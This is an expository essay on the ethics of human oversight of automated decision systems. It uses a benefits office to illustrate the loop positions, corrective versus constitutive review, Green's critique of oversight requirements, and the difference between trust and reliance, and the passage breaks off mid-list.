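# Ethical oversight of machine decisions: human override, trustworthiness and the demands placed on supervising humans

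## What overseeing a machine's decisions involves

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person watches a machine that makes or proposes decisions, and can step in when it gets one wrong. Public offices, banks, hospitals and employers use software to assess benefit claims, grant credit, suggest diagnoses and sort job applicants. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past data, while some applies rules that people wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). This seems right, since a claimant can lose money to a bad rule whether a programmer wrote it or a program learned it.

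A benefits office that helps people pay their rent might use software to review 1,000 claims a week. For each claim, the software decides whether to flag it for suspension or leave it in payment. One officer is responsible for checking the software, and she may overrule it by continuing to pay a claim it flagged or suspending one it passed.

The software is an example of a *decision system*, which makes or recommends decisions about people or actions, usually by machine learning. The officer is its *overseer*, the person assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed. *Monitoring* means checking the system's outputs and behaviour against a standard, such as the benefit regulations or the error rate that the office accepts. An *override* replaces, reverses or stops one of the machine's decisions. Overriding is the best-known way to intervene, but an overseer can also refer a case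 to a superior or ask the developers to fix the system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. This working definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

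The word "deliberate" means that catching an error by luck does not count as oversight. A colleague in the payments team who happens to notice a wrong suspension helps the claimant, but nobody gave her the task or trained her for it, and nobody can count on her noticing the next one. Under the definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe, so an officer can be diligent, follow every procedure, and still not oversee effectively. The word "sufficiently" is imprecise, because the definition does not fix how much risk may remain.

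### In, on and over the loop

The officer could do her job in quite different ways. People usually describe these by her position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in a claim and produces a decision, which then takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions and the drawbacks of each.

A human *in the loop* approves each decision. This is the strongest form of control and the slowest, and when there are many decisions, it becomes rubber-stamping. In the benefits office, an officer who spends a full 40-hour week on 1,000 claims has 2.4 minutes for each, too little to review it properly.

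A human *on the loop* lets the system run, watches it, and steps in when an exception comes up. This keeps most of the speed the office bought the software for, but the office must rely on the officer's vigilance, which tends to fade when little happens.

A human *over the loop* sets the system's objectives and reviews its results in aggregate. She might look at a monthly table of suspensions by district and how many were reversed on appeal. One person can supervise a very large system this way, but she learns of individual harm late. By the time the table shows a rise in successful appeals, some of those claimants have already missed their rent.

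Offices can mix the three according to what is at stake. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, has a rule that the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". In the benefits office, the same rule would put the officer in the loop only for suspensions. If the software flags 80 of the 1,000 claims, she has half an hour for each instead of 2.4 minutes, and no claimant loses money through the software's decision alone. But ordering the queue is itself a kind of decision, since whoever is last waits longest, and no human looks at the 920 claims that the software passed.

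One remedy for that gap is to review a sample of decisions afterwards. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS suggests sampling the decision logs at a fixed rate, for example 10%, and including different types of outcome. At that rate, the benefits office would review 100 files a week, including some claims left in payment. This kind of review doesn't fit neatly into either "on" or "over" the loop, because the officer looks at single cases but too late to change their outcomes.

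Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who did this sort of work for three months. The tutors read the conversation logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They could influence later answers but could not stop a bad one from reaching a student, and the researchers used their feedback to update the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered because they saw no effect. Eight people on one course cannot show how common such doubt is, but an officer who reads last month's closed files would have the same reason for it.

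Papers use these terms inconsistently, which causes confusion. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, uses "on the loop" for supervision of aggregate behaviour, which others would call "over the loop". A European set of terms from 2019, which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) repeats, includes a "human in command" who holds ultimate authority over the system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes *control*, which people exercise before or during operation to prevent failures, from *oversight*, which happens afterwards or at the level of policy. By this usage, an officer who stops a suspension before it takes effect exercises control. The label on a job therefore matters less than what happens to the claim if the officer does nothing.

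### Making a decision and correcting one

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguishes two kinds of overseer in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). A *first-degree* overseer has *counterfactual influence*, meaning that the initial decision could have come out differently because of her. Her oversight is *constitutive* because it is part of making the decision. Laux's examples are a doctor who weighs a diagnostic prediction and a judge who weighs a risk score. A *second-degree* overseer comes in only after the initial decision, through a review, an audit or an appeal, and her oversight is *corrective*.

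Laux illustrates the two degrees of oversight with the social media company Meta. Its content moderators, who decide whether a post stays up, provide first-degree oversight. Its Oversight Board, which hears appeals, provides the second degree. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. In the benefits office, the officer who reads a flag and decides whether to suspend a payment has a role like the moderators', and the appeals officer who restores the payment three weeks later has one like the Board's. The two officers need different skills, a point Laux makes about hospitals, where a doctor who works with an AI system must know medicine, while an auditor of the same system may need advanced statistics more.

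Full automation does not remove human influence. A developer chose the score above which the software flags a claim, and that choice shapes every later decision. According to Laux, whether such a developer should have the duties of an overseer depends on the case.

Baum and Laux (2026) have since tightened the distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a human in the loop a *gate*, because the process produces no effective decision without her contribution. They call a human on the loop a *switch*, because the process runs to its end by default but she can prevent, change or override the result. One can tell which role the officer has by imagining that she is ill for a week. She is a gate if no suspensions go out and a switch if they all do.

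Older scales of automation place "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time". Baum and Laux object that this step is a change in kind. In an office, it might be a single software setting that leaves the officer's screen looking much the same. But if the officer does nothing, the suspension now goes through, whereas before it needed the officer's approval and the claimant was protected without it.

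Laux (2023) counted both degrees as oversight, but Baum and Laux reserve the term for the corrective role, and only where the person is prepared for it and in a position to reduce risk. They see someone who must click "approve" on every case as a component of the process, and they are surely right that she oversees nothing if she clicks without judging. Their narrower definition is harder to accept for an officer who reads each flagged file carefully and refuses a fifth of the suspensions, because she is reducing harm just as Gaube and colleagues describe. Baum and Laux can answer that she has two roles, deciding claims and checking the machine. They allow for this, and they recommend a second, independent overseer at a higher level, since a person who helps to run a process may lack the distance to criticise it.

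The officer's role also depends on what counts as "the decision". If it is the flag, she corrects it afterwards, but if it is the suspension, she helps to make it. Manheim and Homewood find the same ambiguity in a factory, where human quality control can be described as a check on the production line or as part of it. For the claimant, the natural point to choose is when the money stops, and a correction before then is worth far more to her than one after. Baum and Laux accordingly treat a weekly batch review as real-time oversight with a delay, provided that no decision takes effect until the review is over.

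They add an *anticipatory* form, in which people set limits in advance and revise them based on experience. For instance, the office could bar the software from flagging anyone with an appeal pending. This may be the only workable form when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, as in a car's emergency braking, and perhaps for AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

### Three aims, each harder than the last

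An overseer's position does not settle what she should achieve there. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, in rising order of difficulty.

The first is *handover*, in which the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the software may crash, or a claimant's income records may contradict the income they declared. The officer needs to be alerted that the case is now hers, and she needs to know enough about it to continue. The EDPS warns against assuming that the alert will come. A system may register high uncertainty and still produce a decision because nobody built in a way for it to defer to a person.

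The second aim is *error detection*. The software has produced an ordinary-looking suspension, and the officer has to notice that it is wrong and decide whether to override it. Whether she can depends on how detectable the error is, her own ability, what she can do about the error, and how independent her judgement still is. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to resemble the warning system's predictions over time. Similarly, an officer who learned what a suspicious claim looks like from years of the software's flags would tend to miss what the software misses.

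The third and most demanding aim is *synergy*, in which human and machine together do better than either would alone. Catching errors is not enough, because overrides can be wrong too. Suppose 100 of the week's 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the officer overrides 30 of these and 40 of the 900 that were right. She corrects 30 errors but adds 40, so the office makes 110 wrong decisions instead of 100. Synergy would require a total below both 100 and the number she would get wrong if she decided all the claims herself.

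None of the three aims makes a bad system acceptable. The EDPS advises in its checklist that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design and should not be used until somebody has dealt with the risks.

### Three kinds of fault

The count of 100 wrong decisions relied on everyone knowing what a wrong decision is, and often they do. But the officer may find quite different kinds of faults, and the skills she needs depend on the kind.

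Some of a machine's mistakes are factual errors. For example, the software might flag a claim for undeclared wages that belong to another man with the same name. Nobody disputes that undeclared wages should be flagged, and the payroll record shows whose wages they are. Supervisors can catch such errors through monitoring, by comparing outputs with source records, drawing samples, and looking for a run of odd flags from one data supplier.

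In other cases the facts are right but the rule does not fit. Suppose that payment stops when a claimant misses two interviews, and the system correctly records that a woman missed two and stops her payments. She was in hospital on both days. A check of the output against the rule would find no error. The officer needs ethical judgement about her particular case to see that the rule exists to find people who have stopped cooperating, and that she is not one of them.

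A third possibility is that the objective is objectionable. Suppose the office has set the software to save as much money as it can. The software has learned from past data that suspensions save most when the claimant is unlikely to appeal, so it flags the incomplete files of such people before everyone else's. Each of those files does lack a form, and the regulations permit suspension for that, so no single decision need involve a factual mistake or a rule stretched to a case it was not meant for. But it is wrong for a public office to start with the people least able to resist it. Objecting to this is a political judgement, because it concerns what the office may pursue at the expense of everyone who depends on it.

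Definitions of oversight tend to group different kinds of failure together. The EDPS, for example, refers to results that are "erroneous, biased, or inappropriate". Specialists recognise that the task is more than technical. Gaube and colleagues list judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's duties, and the summary of the Dagstuhl seminar, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, states that effective oversight requires normative judgement beyond what the law mandates. But monitoring compares results with a standard, so it can only find departures from that standard. More monitoring of this kind will not reveal that the standard gives the wrong answer in a particular case, or that it is the wrong standard altogether.

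Some cases, such as discrimination, can fall on both sides of the division. In the full report of the seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) include discriminatory decisions among the things that overseers should detect. Suppose the software flags immigrants' claims more often than others. The cause may be poor matching of foreign names, which is a factual error. It may also be a rule that demands documents some countries do not issue, or the office's choice to look harder at immigrants. All three would produce the same uneven figures, so an overseer who finds them still has to work out the cause.

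Her position in the loop affects which faults she can see. An officer who reads files one by one may come across the letter from the hospital, but she could read hundreds of incomplete files without noticing which people they tend to belong to. Someone who studies the monthly table could spot that pattern but would never see the letter.

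## Deciding what the human is there for

A benefits office may have several reasons to have an officer supervise its software. The obvious one is to catch wrong suspensions. The officer can also hear a claimant who wants to put her case to somebody, make an exception that no programmer foresaw, or answer for the result when it goes badly. The public may also accept a decision from an official that it would not accept from a program. An officer can do one of these jobs well and fail at the rest, so the office has to know which it wants done.

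### Reasons to put a human over a machine

The argument for having the officer catch errors is that people and software have different abilities. *Humans in the Loop*, by three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), contrasts software, which is fast and consistent but fails on unfamiliar cases, with people, who tire and contradict themselves but can adapt. A driver will steer around a kangaroo at night even if she has never seen one before. But the two together do not necessarily do better than either alone, because they affect each other. People may defer to the machine, for example, or lose the skill they would need to correct it. Crootof and colleagues call the assumption that the combination must do better the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which leave out these effects.

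Catching a machine's errors can be hard. *Human oversight of AI* (Langer, Baum and Laux, In-Mind) describes an imaginary hospital tool, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while the doctors who check it would get 80% right. If a doctor replaced DocBot's diagnosis whenever she disagreed, the final diagnosis would always be her own, and accuracy would fall to 80%. She helps only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about. Even Solove and Matsumi (2024), who doubt that algorithms are ready to make decisions about people, accept that humans often review algorithmic output badly. As an error-catcher, then, the officer succeeds if the office's wrong decisions do less harm with her than without her.

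A claimant also has an interest in how the office reaches its decision. If she loses her rent money, she needs to know why so that she can decide whether to accept the decision or fight it. Software often cannot give a reason, since some machine-learning systems are too complex even for their designers to explain. The officer may not know the reason either. If the officer sees only a flag, she may search the file for something that could justify it and tell the claimant that. Because the officer made the decision, this is the real reason, provided that she would have refused to suspend the payment without it. A hearing succeeds if the claimant learns the actual ground and can answer it, and if her answer can change the outcome. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the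 system and neglects whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

Another reason to involve a human is to handle exceptions. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment, assuming that the hospital can give blood transfusions. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows this can adjust it. In the benefits office, the woman who missed two interviews while in hospital deserves a similar adjustment. A human can also show mercy by sparing someone to whom the rule applies exactly as intended. For example, an officer might let off a man who missed both interviews through carelessness, because the man's children would lose their home if his benefits were suspended.

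A programmer could write hospital stays into the rule, and probably should. The case for a human rests on the exceptions that nobody thought of in advance. The case against is that like cases should be treated alike, and a human may not do that. An officer may show no mercy to a careless man who is rude on the telephone, though his children need their home just as much. Crootof and colleagues warn that this consistency disappears if tailoring becomes the default. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers some discipline through three considerations, individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Here they mean how far the rule takes account of this claimant's circumstances, how uncertain its result is for her, and how badly a mistake would hurt her. The officer makes exceptions well if she would make the same one for anyone else in the same position, which the office can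 check by comparing files.

Someone also has to answer for the decision. Without an officer, a claimant who complains may hear only that the computer decided. But naming an officer as responsible can also protect everyone above her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control and warns against making her a scapegoat. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold her responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An officer with 2.4 minutes for each file does not have enough time. This purpose is met when the people who answer for a suspension are those who could have prevented it, and they will often include whoever bought the software.

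Finally, a human may make the exercise of power more legitimate. The officer who stops a claimant's rent money could lose her own job and need the same benefit. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their theory of "role-reversible judgment" on this possibility. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, connects their theory to democracy because under the rule of law, whoever dispenses justice must also be subject to it.

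An office can easily appear legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, so an office has a motive to add a human regardless of what she does. Langer, Baum and Laux report strong evidence that a human presence makes people more willing to accept AI, and much weaker evidence that it reduces the risks. High approval in a survey is therefore weak evidence of success. A better sign would be that claimants still accept the arrangement once they know how long the officer spends on each file and how often she overrules the software.

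### A right to a human decision

Some European writers treat having a human in the loop as a fundamental right. Those who make the strong form of the argument believe that letting a machine decide an important matter reduces a person to her data, which wrongs her even if the decision is correct. In a weaker form, the human matters because of what human involvement makes possible, such as a hearing or attention to unusual circumstances. Neither form applies to every use of software, because predicting which sewers need repair doesn't affect anyone's dignity. Crootof and colleagues think that dignity and reason-giving might justify keeping a judge in prison sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

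The legal scholar Aziz Huq disagrees. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he argues that a right to a human decision could block improvements in public institutions, and he sees no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine's are harder to remedy. He would rather improve the machines than replace them with people, though he concedes that people may handle some decisions better. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* recommends a right to treatment by a "well-calibrated instrument", roughly one whose predictions match how often the predicted thing happens. It adds that individual appeals can make matters worse. If mainly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, and the grades are right, sympathetic reviewers may add more errors than they remove.

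This is a good answer to anyone who wants a human decision for its accuracy, but not to the woman in hospital. Better calibration would not have helped her, because the mistake lay in applying the rule. It seems easier to defend a narrower right for claimants to reach a person who will listen and can change the decision before the money stops. The office could then use software for most of its work. But claimants who are ill or frightened of officials may never ask for that person, so the office would have to contact them first.

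### When the reasons conflict

Suppose the software proposes 80 suspensions in a week, of which 20 are wrong. The officer telephones all 80 claimants, explains the reason for the proposed suspension, and listens to their replies. She then cancels 12 of the wrong suspensions, but also 18 of the 60 right ones, because some people tell a convincing story. That leaves 8 wrong suspensions and 18 wrong payments, a total of 26 mistakes, compared with 20 if the software had acted alone. If the office counted only errors, it should remove her, but she has given 80 people a hearing they would not otherwise have had.

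She also changes the kinds of error the office makes. The number of households that wrongly lose their rent money falls from 20 to eight, but 18 others keep money they were not entitled to. An office that thinks a wrongful suspension is much worse than an overpayment could reasonably keep her on both grounds. If she were a poor judge of people and cancelled only the 18 correct suspensions, there would be a real conflict, because the hearings would cost public money and save nobody from a mistake. The office could not resolve it by letting her listen without any influence over the decision, since that would hardly be a hearing. Crootof and colleagues call it "debatably worthwhile" to give up accuracy for dignity, and "probably problematic" to give it up to have someone to blame.

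Other purposes also conflict. An officer who expects to answer personally for every cancelled suspension will probably show less mercy. Slowing the process gives her time to notice a bad suspension, but if new claims are in the same queue, those claimants wait longer for their first payment.

### What goes wrong when nobody states the role

Policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what she is for, according to Crootof and colleagues. They distinguish nine roles, which can overlap. In the benefits office, these would make quite different demands:

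| Role | What the officer is there to do | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right factual errors, rules that do not fit the case, and biased results | Power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | A stop control and a way to pay claims by hand |
| Justificatory | Give claimants the reasons | Insight into the software's result |
| Dignitary | Make sure that claimants deal with a person | Time with each claimant |
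| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | Show that the office has done something about the risks | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to take her time |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Only to be there |
| Interface | Enter claimants' details and pass on the results | Training in the software and in plain speech |

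Suppose the office's policy says only that "an officer will review every suspension". The manager expects the officer to catch errors, the union is glad that the job exists, the lawyers are glad to have a named person to hold responsible, and claimants believe that they can talk to someone. But the supplier has given the officer a screen with a flag and a "confirm" button. She can't see why the software flagged a file, and she has no time for phone calls. Most of these people will be disappointed, although nobody has lied to them, and the office can't tell whether she is doing her job badly because it never decided what doing it well would mean. Crootof and colleagues describe the result at a vehicle licensing counter, where a powerless clerk can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do".

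Something similar happened with school examinations in the UK in 2020, when the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Its advice had some value, but the group was not a corrective safeguard.

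When nobody states the human's role, the motive for keeping a human involved can also stay hidden. Professionals who want to keep their jobs may argue that they are needed to correct the machine, and sometimes they are. But if their real aim is to protect their jobs, the argument draws attention away from demanding better software, another remedy for errors, as Crootof and colleagues note. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the human's role, or at least to require whoever designs or uses the system to state it.

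The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but its account of what the human is there for is incomplete. Langer, Baum and Laux criticize it for concentrating on reducing risk, where the evidence for oversight is limited, and overlooking other ways a human could help, such as explaining decisions and letting people contest them.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

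A clear role helps only if someone can perform it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the promise of a human overseer reassures legislators, courts and the public, so governments adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected. When harm follows, agencies and vendors can blame the overseer. On this view, a requirement meant to protect people can leave them worse off than no requirement.

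One of Green's cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court called COMPAS "merely one tool" and stressed that a judge can reject parts of its assessment. It also required warnings about the program's limitations. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača in which warnings of this kind had limited effects. The score was acceptable partly because judges could disagree with it, but that does not show that they will disagree at the right times.

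Green would require two stages before an agency could adopt an algorithm. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for this decision at all and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. The public then reviews the justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if it wins approval. The benefits office, for example, might test its officers on old files whose right outcome is known, some with the software's flags and some without, and publish the results before the council votes. If the officers did no better than the software alone, the office could not present them as a safeguard against error.

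The proposal has drawbacks. Trials take time, and the office's existing methods, which no one has had to justify, may be worse than the software. It would be fair to test those methods on the same files. Public approval also does not guarantee fair treatment for a small and unpopular group of claimants. These are reasons to design the procedure carefully, but they do little to justify relying on a safeguard the office has never tested.

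### Is an imperfect check better than none?

A stronger objection to Green is that claimants need protection now, and even a mediocre overseer will stop some wrong suspensions. The experience of Michigan's unemployment agency seems to support this. Its fraud-detection system, MIDAS, accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. If they didn't respond, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

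Human review cut the number of wrong fraud findings in every hundred from 93 to 44, if the cases were alike. But reviewers may have received cases with better evidence, and the figures do not show how much fraud they let pass. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to believe that the reviewers were useless, and someone falsely accused in Michigan had good reason to want a human reviewer.

But the same figures support Green. An agency whose fraud accusations are wrong 44% of the time should not be making them, with or without a reviewer. The reply compares a supervised system only with an unsupervised one, when the agency could also have run neither. Compared with stopping, an imperfect check may do harm by making a very bad system look tolerable for another few years.

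So the reply holds for a system that is already running and that nobody involved can stop, provided that the human removes more harm than she adds. Green does not think that deleting the oversight requirement alone would solve the problem. A sensible office would keep its reviewer for now, tell claimants how much she can do, and set a date by which it must either show that the arrangement works or switch the software off. The reply does not justify buying a new system that relies on an untested reviewer.

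### Four courses open to the office

Green's framework is based on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much *discretion* the decision needs. Discretion is the authority to depart from a rule or recommendation for reasons specific to the case. The benefits office may need to give the human a different role in each kind of decision it makes.

It can appoint an overseer where the software is good, a person can detect its remaining errors, and a trial shows that officers do detect them. A plausible example is wages matched to the wrong man of the same name, because an officer can confirm the error from the payroll record in a minute or two.

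If the same fault keeps coming back, the office should redesign the system. An officer shouldn't have to correct the same supplier's bad data every week when someone should have fixed the problem once. The office could also have the software pass cases of undocumented hardship to a person, as the EDPS suggests, or allow it to continue payments but not stop them.

When a decision depends mostly on judging circumstances, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing two interviews, the office should leave it to a human. Software might still collect the dates and letters for the officer, but a recommendation would add little and could sway her before she has heard the claimant.

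The office should not automate certain tasks, even though a machine would do them efficiently. For example, it should not use software to pick out the people least likely to appeal. Handing the list to an officer would not help, because even if she read every file carefully, corrected each factual mistake and heard each claimant out, the office would still be starting with the people least able to resist.

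## Deciding how far the machine deserves trust

Even after the benefits office has explained its officer's role to her, she still has to decide how much weight to give the software. The office gains nothing from the software if she works out every claim from the beginning, or from her review if she accepts every flag. She needs to know which flags she can act on after a quick look and which need half an hour, which depends on what the software is good at.

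Suppliers and governments often ask whether a system is "trustworthy", but philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be trustworthy at all. They disagree partly about what the word means, but their dispute also affects what evidence the officer should want and whom she should turn to after a failure.

### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that something will perform, as people do with seat belts, buses and central heating. On most philosophical accounts, *trust* is reliance plus a further element, which Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call the "extra factor". In their example, a patient relies on a physician's medical training, but if he trusts her, he also expects her to act in his interest.

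The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that people who trust someone count on their goodwill. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) traces a famous example to her. Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that people in Königsberg could arrange part of their day around it. They relied on him without trusting him. If Kant had skipped his walk one afternoon, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but they could hardly have felt betrayed, because he had promised them nothing.

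Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is. Some follow Baier and say it is goodwill, while others say it is a commitment or a moral obligation. All of these seem to require a mind, which is a problem for anyone who wants to trust software. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

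*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) makes the case against the group in detail. According to Ryan, someone who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes that they are competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. All of these can be true when the other party is software. But trust also leaves room for betrayal and involves a belief about why the other party will act. On an *affective* account, they act out of goodwill, moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On a *normative* account, they have an obligation to act and can appropriately be blamed for breaking it. Ryan argues that present AI meets neither condition, because nothing matters to it and it cannot bear responsibility.

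On the *rational* account, trusting someone only means predicting that they will perform. Software can meet this condition, but Ryan considers it reliance rather than trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him while the sanctions last, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. An account based only on past behaviour cannot distinguish him from a decent employer with the same record.

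Ryan also worries that if people call a self-driving car trustworthy and it crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, the manufacturer can blame the car. He wants the people who developed and deployed the system to remain responsible, and he has no objection to trusting them.

### Two defences of trustworthy AI

One reply is that Ryan's conditions suit people and should not apply to machines. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that one can sensibly judge whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without knowing whether cars have goodwill. On their view, anything is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions.

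They distinguish two sources of a function. A knife's *design function* is whatever its maker intended. Its *etiological function* comes from the history of knives, which have benefited their owners by cutting things. That benefit helps explain why knives still exist. If the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

Simion and Kelp's example of a conflict is an AI system for diagnosing cancer whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It does everything its design requires. If a machine's obligations came only from its design, this system would be as trustworthy as one that finds the tumours, which is absurd. Diagnostic systems exist partly because they find tumours, so Simion and Kelp can explain what is wrong with one that misses the simplest.

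The same idea helps Simion and Kelp explain why trustworthy systems need different properties. A system that scores creditworthiness should be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. A complicated diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. On this view, a system is trustworthy for a particular job, which is useful to the benefits office. It is less clear that Simion and Kelp have found anything beyond reliability, because a machine with a strong disposition to do what machines of its kind are for sounds much like a reliable machine whose job has been correctly specified.

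In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) accept that AI lacks motives and moral obligations, and conclude that trust in AI must be distinct from trust in people. But both kinds of trust require reliability and something ethical in addition, and both offer some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and cannot be certain of the outcome. The ethical part is something like goodwill in people, and features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy in AI systems.

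Their main evidence that reliability is not enough comes from systems that detect skin cancer. In tests, some of these have matched or outperformed doctors. But some do significantly worse on dark skin, and it may be impossible to reconstruct how a system reached a wrong diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues want a word for a system that is both accurate and free of such faults, and European policy already uses "trustworthy".

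The example is weaker than it looks because a system that fails on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. Stating its reliability separately for each group would describe the fault without the word "trust". Transparency and human autonomy are better examples, since a system could be accurate for everyone and still leave people with no way to question it.

Zanotti and colleagues also consider Ryan's worry that talk of trust removes responsibility from humans. They answer that extending the notion of reliance to include ethics carries the same risk, because people might then think engineers can settle ethical questions at the design stage. This may be true, but it shows only that either term can be misused, and an office that calls its software trustworthy still has to say who will be responsible when it fails.

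### What the dispute changes for the overseer

Much of the officer's work is the same whichever side is right. She has to know how often and on which claims the software is wrong, and what happens to the claimant if she misses an error. Viehoff suggests that either concept of trust would work well enough if everyone shared it and knew what they meant by it, but often they do not.

The most dangerous confusion for an overseer is about whether a trustworthy system still needs monitoring. Viehoff describes an account by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò on which a person trusts a system when she relies on it and does not plan to gather more information about what it can do. On a related account by C. Thi Nguyen, trusting something means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will work as expected. An officer who trusted the software in either sense would have stopped overseeing it. So when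 a manager tells her that the system is trustworthy, she should ask whether this means it needs less checking or none.

The distinction between trust and reliance also affects what the officer can expect in unfamiliar cases. Suppose a conscientious colleague of hers has never handled a claim from someone leaving prison. She has some reason to expect him to notice that the case is unusual and ask for help, because he cares about getting claims right. She has no similar reason for confidence in software that has never processed such a claim, and it may produce a flag that looks like any other. She should therefore rely on the software only for roughly the kinds of claims it has been shown to handle well, but she can reasonably trust her colleague with some claims unlike those he has handled before.

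Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who would expect competent people with the same evidence to agree on how reliable something is, but not on whether to trust. If the officer and her manager disagree about relying on the software, they can look for the missing evidence, perhaps by checking another hundred files, but those files may not settle a disagreement about trusting the supplier.

Speaking only of reliance has a drawback. Viehoff argues that if machines cannot be objects of trust, people cannot distrust them either. Durán and Pozzi note that distrust carries a moral criticism, which a mere lack of trust does not. A claimant who says "I distrust this system" may mean that somebody built it to work against people like her, and "I do not rely on it" does not express that. But her criticism applies to the people who chose the system at least as well as to the software, so the officer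 can take the complaint seriously and raise it with them.

In the benefits office, then, it seems best to say that the officer relies on the software for a stated kind of claim, and trusts or distrusts the people responsible for it. The officer must still find out how much reliance is justified.

### Believing a result that nobody can follow

She cannot follow how the software reached its result. Philosophers call a process *epistemically opaque* when a person does not have access to all the steps that matter to the result, or cannot check them. Many programs perform more steps than any human could check in a lifetime. If a belief were justified only when someone had checked every step, scientists would have to give up most of the beliefs they base on computer results.

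*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) adapts *process reliabilism* to scientists' use of computer simulations. On this theory, developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. Under the adapted theory, *computational reliabilism*, a person who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified, even if she could not follow the computation.

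She still needs reasons to think that the simulation is reliable, and they have to come from outside it. Durán and Formanek give four sources, which could be adapted to the benefits office:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that a program carries out its underlying model correctly, and validation checks how well the model represents the world for its intended use. The office could verify that the software counts missed interviews as the regulations say, and validate its flags against old files whose right outcome is known.
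- *Robustness analysis.* If models with quite different structures give the same result, it is less likely to come from a quirk in one of them. Durán and Formanek cite a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other used a network of populations. The office could see whether a second program, built differently, flags the same claims. If both learned from the same faulty payroll data, their agreement would mean little.
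- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* The office could ask how this software, and the methods in it, have performed in other places.
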